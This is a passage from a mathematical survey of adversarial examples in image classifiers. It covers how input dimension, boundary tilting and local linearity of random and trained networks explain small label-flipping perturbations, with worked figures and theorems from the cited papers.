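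A strongly tilted classifier can also have good test accuracy, as did the SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on rescaled pixels. Its weights were concentrated in a few pixels at the edge of the image, which is the reverse of the thin problem. An attacker could therefore change the label without touching the digit. The classifier was vulnerable because those pixels hardly vary in the data, so small changes to them had a large effect on its output.

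Whitening the data, which rescales every principal component, not just every pixel, to the same variance, had an even more extreme effect. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.5%, but its weight vector was almost at right angles to the nearest-centroid direction, and perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its labels. Random noise of that size would also change them. The 10⁻¹⁸ figure is partly a numerical artefact, because rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening greatly magnified them. The low test error did not reveal this problem, which a minimum variance for rescaling would prevent.

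### Comparing the classifier with the true labelling

The margin criterion tells an attacker how to change the classifier's output but ignores whether the true label changes too. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, require an adversarial example to keep its true label. They consider a linear classifier with weights w and a true labelling that is also linear, with weights w*. Both boundaries pass through the origin. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, and let θ be the angle between w and w*. Their textbook proves that x has an adversarial example if

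|w*·x| / ‖w*‖ > (|w·x| / ‖w‖) · |cos θ|.

The fraction on the left is the distance from x to the true boundary, and the fraction on the right is the distance from x to the classifier's boundary. Moving x straight to the classifier's boundary brings it closer to the true boundary by at most the second distance times |cos θ|. If the true boundary is farther from x than this product, a slightly longer step changes the classifier's label but not the true label.

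For example, let θ be 60 degrees, and let x be 1 from the classifier's boundary and 0.6 from the true one. A step of just over 1 along w crosses the classifier's boundary but moves x only about 0.5 closer to the true one, so the attack succeeds. The condition is always met if the classifier's boundary is the closer of the two. Meeting it guarantees that an adversarial example exists, but the perturbation may be large, because the step has to be as long as the distance from x to the classifier's boundary. The condition does not include the number of input dimensions.

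Under Petersen and Zech's definition, the thin problem has no adversarial examples, even though an attack at ε = 0.04 reduces accuracy to 2.3%. The noise in this problem can produce any input, and the true label of an input is whichever class is more likely to have produced it. The best classifier assigns this label to every input, so any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the true label. Whether the drop in accuracy counts as a failure depends on whether the true label should be recomputed for the altered input or remain the class that produced the original.

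People usually still see the original object in an adversarial image, so they would not change its label. The mixed problem models this situation better. Suppose a person labels inputs by the strong coordinate alone, while the classifier also uses the 9,999 weak ones. The person's weight vector and the classifier's are then 45 degrees apart, and an attacker can reverse the evidence from the weak coordinates without affecting the person's judgement.

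Vilucchio and colleagues derive an exact condition for attacks of this kind. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's label but leaves the true score w*·x exactly as it was, a stricter requirement than keeping the true label. For ℓ∞ attacks, a consistent attack exists if and only if

ε · minᵥ ‖w − v·w*‖₁ ≥ |w·x|,

where v ranges over all numbers. The minimum measures how much of w remains after removing as much of w* as possible. In the mixed problem, it is 199.98, compared with 201.98 for the whole of w. An attacker who may not touch the strong coordinate therefore needs a budget only 1% larger.

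Under the ℓ2 norm, the remaining part has length ‖w‖₂·sin θ, so the budget must grow by a factor of 1/sin θ, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees and almost 10 at 6 degrees. If the classifier matches the true labelling perfectly, no consistent attack exists under any norm.

For normally distributed inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate how often consistent attacks exist. Of two classifiers that match the true weights equally well, the one that puts its remaining weight on low-variance directions is more vulnerable, as boundary tilting predicts. Their results link overfitting to vulnerability less clearly. Giving a classifier more features than the task needs raised its error on some measures of robustness and lowered it on others, and the trends for consistent attacks reverse when the number of extra features becomes extreme.

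More training data reduced all the measured errors. But if the true weights can take any value in a continuous range, even the best estimate from a finite sample is slightly misaligned with them, so some consistent attacks remain. When the true weights are sparse or take only a few discrete values, enough data can allow exact recovery, which would remove these attacks.

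## Whether more input dimensions mean more vulnerability

In the ℓ∞ criterion for a linear classifier, the attacker's shift ε‖w‖₁ and the score w·x + b both include contributions from every input coordinate. Adding coordinates can raise both, so whether the classifier becomes easier to fool depends on which grows faster.

Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight magnitude m fixed as the number of inputs d grew, which makes the shift εmd grow in proportion to d. Tanay and Griffin objected that if the distributions of weights and pixel values stay fixed, the score also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues considered networks with the usual random starting weights, which shrink as 1/√d to keep the typical size of a score fixed. The shift then grows as √d.

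| Claim | Held fixed as d grows | Shift grows as | Score grows as | Ratio grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Average weight magnitude | d | Not considered | Not considered |
| Tanay and Griffin | Distributions of weights and pixels | d | d | Constant |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Typical size of the score | √d | Constant | √d |

### The ratio objection

The clean half-images fit the ratio objection exactly. Each extra pixel in the right half adds 0.5 to the score's distance from zero and ε to the shift, so the attacker needs a budget of 0.5 at any resolution.

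The score grows in proportion to d, though, only if the products of weights and pixels mostly have the same sign. If the weights have random signs unrelated to the image, the products partly cancel, and the score typically grows only as √d. The attacker chooses the sign of every change, so the shift still grows as d. The ratio of shift to score therefore grows as √d, even though the distributions of weights and pixels have not changed. The ratio stays constant only if the weights are also aligned with the images.

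Tanay and Griffin tested their objection by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They filled in the new pixels by linear interpolation and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. The linear SVM's test error stayed at 2.7%, and the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so the perturbations were about equally visible. The weights looked similar at both sizes.

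This is good evidence that a linear classifier can have many more inputs without becoming easier to fool. But both SVMs were regularised more strongly than was best for accuracy. Noise on 40,000 pixels creates many more low-variance directions than noise on 784, so a weakly regularised SVM, which relies on such directions, might have been easier to fool on the large images.

### The square-root result for one neuron

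If a neuron's d weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/d, and the pixel values have a mean square of 1, the score w·x has a variance of 1 for any d. Designers choose this scaling because it keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer.

The average magnitude of such a weight is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d. Adding up d of them gives ‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.80√d, so the attack shifts the score by

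ε‖w‖₁ ≈ 0.80·ε√d.

With ε = 0.01, the shift is small for a digit image but larger than almost any score for a photograph. The last column of the table follows from the normal distribution of the scores.

| Input | d | Average weight magnitude | Shift | Share of scores whose sign the attack can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.44 | 34% |
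| ImageNet photograph (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 0.002 | 3.1 | 99.8% |

The growth is the same under the ℓ2 norm if the attacker may change each pixel by the same amount at every image size, because the Euclidean length of w stays close to 1 while the budget grows as ε√d.

This corrects the 2014 argument but keeps its point that many tiny changes add up to a large one. A photograph has 192 times as many inputs as an image of a digit, but the attacker can shift the score only 14 times as far because the individual weights are smaller.

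### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for deep ReLU networks before training. They assume the commonly used He initialisation, which gives weights a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. They also assume that the ReLUs block half of their inputs regardless of the weights, and the factor of 2 compensates for this. Weights in different layers must be independent, and weights entering the same unit must be uncorrelated.

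Under these conditions, the ℓ2 norm of each score's input gradient does not depend on d. If every input also has the same pattern of connections to the output, each entry of the gradient typically has size 1/√d, so the ℓ1 norm grows as √d. Fully connected networks meet this last condition, and convolutional networks meet it except near the edges of the image.

The proof follows every path from a pixel to the output. The derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is the sum, over all paths with no blocked unit, of the product of the weights along the path. In a network with one hidden layer of h units, each pixel has h paths. The weight variance and the one-half chance of passing a ReLU give each path an average squared contribution of 1/d × 1/h. Contributions from different paths are uncorrelated, so their squares simply add up:

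h × 1/(dh) = 1/d.

A wider layer adds paths but weakens each one by the same factor. The result is therefore almost independent of the network's depth and width, and image size matters more than architecture.

The theorem does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged. More importantly, it applies to untrained networks, whose predicted labels are not yet useful. Training changes both the gradients and the margins, so only experiments can show whether the √d growth persists after training.

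### Copied pixels and independent weights

The SVM experiment and the theorem do not conflict, because the weights behave differently in the two cases. Suppose we enlarge an image of a digit by replacing each pixel with a 7 × 7 block of copies. A linear classifier can keep the same scores by dividing each weight equally among the 49 copies. The weights then shrink as 1/d, ‖w‖₁ does not change, and an ℓ∞ attacker needs a perturbation of the same size as before.

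Independent random weights with variance 1/d shrink only by a factor of 7. The 49 weights in a block partly cancel when they multiply identical pixels, so the typical size of the score stays the same. But the attacker can change each copy separately so that the effects on the score don't cancel, which makes the shift seven times as large.

The two cases also imply different ℓ2 budgets for Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits. Evenly divided weights would raise the budget from 4.6 to about 33, whereas independent random weights would leave it at about 4.6. The measured budget is 31, close to the figure for evenly divided weights.

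A regularised SVM divides weight evenly between identical pixels because this gives the smallest sum of squares for the same scores. Gradient descent from a random start doesn't even out these weights, because it gives them identical updates. The random differences between their starting values remain unless weight decay shrinks them, as in the 2023 proof about two-layer ReLU networks on low-dimensional subspaces.

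Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover starting weights are the main cause. They argue that if training runs to convergence, the first-layer weights become combinations of the training inputs, and the leftovers no longer contribute. They accept that leftovers can still matter in practice, because training always stops after a finite number of steps.

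Haldar and colleagues offer an explanation that depends on the data. They assume that each cluster of inputs has a small random offset spread over all the input coordinates. The network learns to use these offsets, and an attacker can exploit them without changing the content that people use to recognise the image. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence, they prove that the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation an attacker needs tends to zero as the gap grows between the number of input coordinates and the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. This gap is large for real images. Three estimation methods put the intrinsic dimension at 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10.

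The offsets are similar to the evidence in the thin problem, because each new coordinate adds a little information about the class. Exact copies of a pixel add none, so the theorem does not explain why copying pixels would harm a network. If Haldar and colleagues are right about convergence, copying should do no lasting harm.

### Enlarged images after training

In practice, more input dimensions do make networks trained in the ordinary way more vulnerable. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) replaced each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b copies and trained networks that differed only in the fully connected layer. Without adversarial training, the networks for larger images were far more vulnerable. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length. The √d theorem predicts no change in vulnerability at a fixed Euclidean length, so vulnerability may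 have grown even faster than √d.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove that this loss of robustness is unnecessary. Any classifier for the small digits can handle the large ones if it first averages each block. To change the averages as before, the attacker must alter b² pixels in each block instead of one, which takes a perturbation b times as large in ℓ2 norm but no larger at any pixel. The best achievable robustness per pixel is therefore the same at every size. As this result predicts, the ℓ2 budgets that adversarially trained networks withstood doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the weakness of ordinary networks on large digits comes from the training process.

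They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images. The two kinds of image have almost the same number of input dimensions (3,136 and 3,072), but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Differences in robustness between datasets may therefore have little to do with image size, which weakens dimension as an explanation for why attacks on photographs are fainter than attacks on digits.

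Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured gradients as well as vulnerability. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, making versions with 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels per edge, and trained convolutional networks on each size, keeping the number of parameters the same. They spaced out the filter weights for the larger images so that the filters covered the same part of the picture. They also varied the strength of PGD training, starting from none.

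After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Since d is 64 times larger for the largest images than for the smallest, this implies a gradient norm about eight times as large. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. As PGD training got stronger, the growth with d shrank and eventually disappeared. Accuracy started to fall only when the growth had almost disappeared, and networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at every image size.

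These networks therefore start out like the neuron with independent random weights and move towards the one with evenly divided weights as PGD training gets stronger. Weight decay and gradient penalties may have the same effect. However, strengthening PGD training further quickly reduced accuracy, and people still could not see the changes in many adversarial examples.

The attacks in this experiment had an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image. The first-order rule is most reliable for such small changes, so the experiment is weaker evidence for √d growth at the larger budgets that most attacks use.

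Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the choice of layers can also weaken the link with dimension. Average pooling replaces a group of *a* units with their mean, which gives each unit a fixed weight of 1/*a* instead of a random weight of about 1/√*a*. If a network shrinks the image to a single value per channel by average pooling alone, its gradient entries at initialisation shrink as 1/d, as they do with evenly divided weights. For each of three ways of shrinking the image, they trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The networks with average pooling were the most robust and nearly as accurate as the others, but they were more vulnerable than the theory implies. Training had made their gradients about ten times as large as at initialisation.

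### The gap between training and test images

After about 50 passes through the training data, the loss gradients on test images kept growing and stayed proportional to √d, while those on training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on image size, even without PGD training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that training reduces the gradients near the training images, but that elsewhere the network tends to return to the large gradients it had before training.

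There may be a simpler reason for part of this gap. They measured the gradient of the loss, which equals

Σₖ qₖ(∇f_c − ∇fₖ),

where c is the correct class, f_c is its score, and qₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The term for k = c is zero, so only the probabilities of wrong classes count. A network that has memorised its training images gives those classes almost no probability. Its loss gradient is then tiny on these images even if its scores are steep. On a test image that it confidently misclassifies, the loss gradient reflects the full difference between the score gradients. The gap in loss gradients therefore does not establish an equally large gap in the gradients of the scores.

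The training curves suggest some kind of overfitting. On the largest images, the test error kept falling, but the test loss began to rise after 40 to 50 passes, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping at the lowest test loss gave a more robust but somewhat less accurate network. Tanay and Griffin's conjecture also links vulnerability to overfitting, but here the extra training improved accuracy on new images, so the added vulnerability was not simply a by-product of worse classification.

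### Photographs at different resolutions

Enlarging images by copying pixels tests the effect of dimension alone, because it adds no information. A real photograph gains detail at higher resolution, which could help a classifier or give it more faint patterns to rely on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, shrinking them from 256 × 256 pixels. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way as with copied pixels. With PGD training, though, networks achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-sized photographs than on the shrunken ones, because the extra detail was useful to them.

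The largest test so far is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank three sets of large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge and trained 192 networks, combining four architectures with ordinary training and three defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the square root of this figure, which is the typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

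| Images | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 3.9 times |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.4 times |
| AI-generated images, classified by generator | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 4.8 times |

A √d rule would predict a reduction of 6.25 times. Nearly all of these most robust networks were adversarially trained, so the smaller reductions fit the finding that PGD training weakens the effect of dimension. Among the undefended networks for food and AI-generated images, the reduction ranged from about 2.6 to 11.5 times. The direction of the effect is consistent, but √d predicts its size only roughly.

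Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the networks, although they found real image classes too concentrated for the usual proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable to apply. One of their architectures uses a CLIP image encoder, which always receives images resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Without any defence, the typical change needed to fool this architecture on the food images still fell from 0.0020 for the smallest originals to 0.0008 for the largest. The encoder had the same number of inputs throughout, so something else that varies with resolution must have contributed.

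*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also worse on very small images under every attack except Carlini and Wagner's. Shrinking an image too far may remove the robust differences between classes along with the fragile ones.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that networks adversarially trained on 224 × 224 pixel images were most robust to ℓ∞ attacks when tested at 256 × 256 or 288 × 288. This appears to reverse the expected link between input dimension and vulnerability. Accuracy on unaltered images also improved, which probably explains much of the gain, because an image that a network misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. The benefit shrank with larger perturbation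 budgets, because attacks gained strength faster than accuracy improved. Under the ℓ2 norm, the gains were marginal when the budget per pixel stayed the same. Testing at 288 × 288 raises the number of input dimensions by only 65%, so a modest gain in accuracy could outweigh the effect of dimension.

### How many pixels the attacker controls

Resolution also determines how finely an attacker can shape the perturbation. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tests this with the network's input size held fixed, using a detector that flags images from classes outside its training data. The detector took inputs of 384 × 384 pixels, made by enlarging CIFAR images. Attacks that could change all the enlarged pixels worked better than attacks that could change only the original 32 × 32 pixels before enlargement.

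The linear arithmetic explains why. Changing one original pixel moves a block of about 12 × 12 enlarged pixels together, so the attacker must choose one sign for the summed effect of those 144 pixels on the score. This restriction doesn't weaken an ℓ∞ attack if the pixels' gradients all have the same sign, but it makes the attack about 12 times weaker if the signs are random, because the effects partly cancel. The restriction did weaken the attack, which suggests that the detector's gradients vary within blocks, as independent random weights would, although a detector may not behave like an ordinary classifier.

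## Proofs of local linearity in random networks

The √d theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives the size of an untrained network's gradient at the input. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on whether the gradient stays nearly constant over the whole step. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that it does in most networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. These theorems and their extensions to deeper networks are the closest anyone has come to proving it.

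### A random network with one hidden layer

The network has d inputs, k hidden units and a single score,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over the hidden units and ψ is the activation function, for example a ReLU. Each weight vector wᵢ has independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, as it would if its coordinates had a typical size of 1.

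With these choices, every wᵢ·x follows a standard normal distribution. The score adds up k terms with random signs and divides by √k, so its typical size depends on neither k nor d. The same is true of the length of the gradient,

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ.

For a ReLU, the typical score and the length of the gradient are both about √½, or 0.71.

If the network were exactly linear, the distance from x to the boundary would be |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. This distance is typically about 1. With d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so the attacker would have to move it by only about 1% of its length. This estimate holds for the real network only if its gradient hardly changes within that distance.

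### From small curvature to a one-step attack

When ψ is smooth, the matrix of second derivatives measures how fast the gradient changes:

∇²f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ″(wᵢ·x)wᵢwᵢᵀ.

Along a fixed direction u of length 1, each unit contributes to the curvature in proportion to (wᵢ·u)², which is typically about 1/d. Because the signs aᵢ are random, the contributions largely cancel, and the total is also about 1/d. The curvature is larger in directions that happen to fit the weights better, but Bubeck and colleagues argue that it is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, in every direction and at all points around x.

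Over a step of length R, the gradient therefore changes by at most about R/√d, again up to logarithmic factors. Since the gradient's length is of order 1, this change is relatively small when R is much smaller than √d. The network can thus be nearly linear over the length of an attack even if it is strongly non-linear over distances comparable to √d.

A short lemma uses the small change in the gradient to show that the attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker moves along the gradient until the first-order approximation predicts a change of η in the score. Let r be the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x, divided by the gradient's length at x. The actual change in the score then differs from η by at most r|η|. If the score is 1, η is −2 and r is 0.1, the new score lies between −1.2 and −0.8, so the label flips. The score and the gradient are both of order 1, so the step also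 has a length of order 1.

With d = 10,000, 1/√d is 0.01. If the logarithms and constants are ignored, the gradient changes by about 0.03 over a step of length 3, or 3% of the input's length. This example illustrates only the scaling, because the proof's explicit bound is much weaker at that size. For 10,000 hidden units and a 5% chance of failure, and assuming that the slope of ψ is at most 1 and changes at a rate of at most 1, the bound allows the gradient to change by about 1.3 over a step of length 1, which is more than the gradient's own length.

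Experiments suggest that much smaller networks already behave this way. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks at each size, with 100 random inputs per network. The gradient's length and the smallest successful step stayed roughly constant as d and k varied. Once d and k both exceeded 50, a single step changed the label every time. The constant step size is better evidence than this success rate, which is not very informative for small d because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient and an input with 50 coordinates has a length of only 7. The same pattern appeared in networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k before every attack succeeded.

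### Creases in ReLU networks

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside each linear piece and undefined at the boundaries between pieces, where the gradient jumps, so they cannot be used to bound the change in the gradient. The proof for ReLU networks instead works by counting the units that switch on or off.

If d = 10,000, a step of length 1 at right angles to x turns the input by about 0.01 radians, so each unit switches with probability 0.01/π, or about 0.3%. In a network with a million hidden units, about 3,200 units switch. Each switch adds a vector of length about 1/√1,000,000 to the gradient or removes one. The signs are random, so the total change has a length of about √(3,200/1,000,000), or 0.06. The gradient has a length of about 0.71, so it changes by only about 8% even though the step crosses thousands of creases.

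This estimate applies to a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights, but an attacker knows them. To cover every direction, the proof checks a fine grid of perturbations and then bounds the change between grid points. Nearby points have nearly the same gradient if the activation is smooth, but a ReLU unit can switch on or off between two arbitrarily close points, so very short distances need a separate argument. Bubeck and colleagues show that fewer than 4d units are likely to switch between a grid point and its neighbours. Any 4d units contribute at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. This is negligible only if k is much larger than d, so the ReLU theorem requires at least about d·log²d hidden units.

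Bubeck and colleagues add that in a ReLU network the attacker could step along Σaᵢwᵢ, a direction that does not depend on x. The same perturbation, with the appropriate sign, then works on most inputs, as it would on a linear classifier. This is possible because a ReLU computes t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 parts of all the units add up to a function that is linear everywhere, with a gradient of length about 0.5. The |t|/2 parts hardly affect the slope in this direction, so the step need only be about 1.4 times as long as one along the full gradient.

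### Narrow, wide and deep networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem in this line, for networks whose layers shrink rapidly, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Bubeck and colleagues then proved a similar result for wide networks with one hidden layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step attack to several layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. In all four papers, the perturbation's length is about 1/√d of the input's, up to factors that grow slowly with d.

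| Result | Activation | Condition on width | Depth | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the one before | Constant | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | Less than exponential in d | One hidden layer | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | From about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) | One hidden layer | One gradient step |
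| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | The narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | Constant | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Almost any continuous function | All widths grow with d, with no upper limit | Constant | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham proved that the gradient stays above a minimum length throughout a ball around x, because a large share of the units in every layer remains active there. When layers shrink fast enough, any such share keeps the gradient from vanishing. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore changes the score at a guaranteed rate until the label flips, even if the path bends, so the proof did not need to show that the gradient is nearly constant.

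In a network with several layers, a unit that switches in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers. Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer. Each term combines the effect of the earlier layers, the units that switch in that layer, and the effect of the later layers. All later activations depend on the few numbers that pass through the narrowest earlier layer, which reduces the number of cases the proof has to check. However, the guarantees weaken quickly with depth, because the constant in the bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

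Bartlett and colleagues also show that the theorem needs some limit on depth. In a wide random ReLU layer, two inputs at an angle θ produce outputs at an angle whose cosine is

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π)·cos θ.

Two inputs at right angles are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. After enough layers, all inputs point in almost the same direction, and the network gives every input of the same length nearly the same score. No perturbation can then flip the label. The theorem assumes at least d³ layers, which is about 480 million for an MNIST digit, so it doesn't describe the robustness of practical networks.

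Montanari and Wu point out that this example is special because the network gives every input the same label. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any region that covers a fixed share of the surface. This property, called isoperimetry, guarantees adversarial examples for a network of any depth if both labels cover a substantial share of the inputs. But very deep random networks compute rougher functions, so one gradient step may fail to find these adversarial examples.

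Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient, a weaker property than near-linearity in every direction. Computing the score and gradient at x uses only a few combinations of the random weights. The rest remain random, so Montanari and Wu can compute the joint distribution of the scores before and after a step along the gradient. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, their formula implies that, in the limit of large d and k, a step of length t flips the label with the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −t and t. This probability is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for 2 and 99.7% for 3. The theorem also covers widths close to d and exponentially large widths, which Bubeck and colleagues had left open for ReLU networks.

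All these theorems consider steps along the gradient, measured in the ℓ2 norm, whereas FGSM steps along the gradient's sign. Near-linearity along the gradient alone would not be enough to prove that FGSM works, but near-linearity in every direction covers FGSM too. With d = 10,000, an FGSM step of about 0.04 per coordinate has the same first-order effect as a gradient step of length 3.

### Convolutional networks

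A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so the weights that act on different parts of an image are not independent. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, avoids this difficulty by using isoperimetry instead of gradients. He treats the channels at each position as a vector and rotates all these vectors in the same way. This has the same effect as rotating the random filters of the first layer, which leaves their distribution unchanged. A random network's output on a fixed input therefore has the same distribution as its output on a randomly rotated copy of that input.

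If the activation is odd, as tanh is, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score, so half of the rotated inputs get each label. By isoperimetry, nearly all of them are then close to an input with the other label. Only the first layer needs to be random and convolutional. There can be any number of later layers, with any widths and weights, provided their activations are also odd. Daniely proves a similar result for ReLU networks of constant depth. Neither proof shows how to find the perturbation.

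In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that a single gradient step of constant length flips the label that a random convolutional network assigns to an input with a probability of at least 95%. The proof requires the network to have constant depth and a twice-differentiable activation, and the number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer. They conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU networks.

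Their argument shows how much the gradient can change while the network stays vulnerable. Suppose the score is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and it changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3, so following it for that distance changes the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip the label. The hard part is bounding how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into small blocks, then bound each block separately.

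Both papers require inputs with many channels. The distance that Daniely guarantees becomes small only as the number of input channels grows. Daniely and Mehalel require the number of channels to be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so the theorems do not strictly apply to photographs fed in as ordinary pixels.

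### Sufficient but not necessary

The theorems show that local linearity, together with a gradient large enough relative to the score, produces adversarial examples in random networks. They also weaken the 2014 account by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed the linearity to designers choosing nearly linear units because they are easy to train. In a wide random network, the linearity arises because the effects of many units average out, and Montanari and Wu prove it for almost any continuous activation. Replacing ReLUs with more curved units would therefore not be enough to remove it at initialisation.

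Adversarial examples do not require local linearity. Daniely and Schacham's proof needs only a gradient that stays large, and Daniely's isoperimetric proof does not use the gradient. A network could therefore be vulnerable even if its gradient changed direction many times within the perturbation budget.

Local linearity is also not sufficient by itself to make adversarial perturbations small, because the gradient must be nearly perpendicular to the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the score equals ∇f(x)·x, so the distance to the boundary is, to first order, the input's length times the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. In a random network with d = 10,000, the cosine is typically about 0.01, which makes the distance about 1% of the input's length. If training reduced the angle to 70 degrees, the distance would be 34% of the input's length, even if the network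 remained just as linear. Training can align a linear classifier's weights with the data in this way, as it did for the SVM that Tanay and Griffin trained on clean half-images.

### Extensions to trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) extend the one-step attack to lazy training, in which a very wide network fits the data while its weights stay close to their random starting values. They prove that such networks remain vulnerable to a single gradient step even when they are guaranteed to generalise well. These networks give useful labels, unlike untrained ones, but the weights of practical networks often move much further as they learn features.

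The proof in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* likewise relies on random starting weights that remain after training. Montanari and Wu also cite a 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues on trained two-layer ReLU networks. The theorem assumes that training reaches a network that classifies every training example correctly, and applies when there are at most about √d examples, which is only 28 for MNIST digits.

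Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with depths of 2 to 8 and 100 units in each hidden layer. They scaled each MNIST image vector to length 28 and attacked 1,000 of the images by gradient descent. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units, roughly the scale the random-network theorems predict. However, gradient descent can follow a curved path, so its success does not show that the trained networks were nearly linear along the way.

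## How linear trained networks are along attack directions

The proofs that random networks are nearly linear assume independent weights, and training removes that independence, so a trained network's linearity within the perturbation budget has to be measured. The same network can look nearly linear on one of the four common measures and strongly curved on another.

### Measures of local linearity

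The most direct measure is the gap between the true loss and its first-order prediction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest gap anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where ℓ is the loss and the maximum runs over all δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. They search for this maximum with 50 gradient steps, which can miss the worst point, so the measured value may be too low. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) computes the gap only at the FGSM perturbation. That is cheaper, but it ignores curvature in every other direction, including those that PGD might use.

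The gap grows with the scale of the loss, and dividing it by the predicted change |δ·∇ℓ(x)| corrects for this. A more serious problem is that the loss is curved even when the scores are perfectly linear. In the MNIST arithmetic from 2014, an aligned perturbation moved a logistic model's activation from −10 to 9.6. For an image of the negative class, this raises the loss by 9.6, but the first-order prediction is only 0.0009 because the loss is almost flat where the model is confident. The prediction is too small by a factor of more than 10,000, even though the score is exactly linear and FGSM still finds the best perturbation. Measuring the gap on the difference between two class scores avoids this problem.

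Another measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at two nearby points:

∇f(x)·∇f(x + δ) / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ ‖∇f(x + δ)‖₂).

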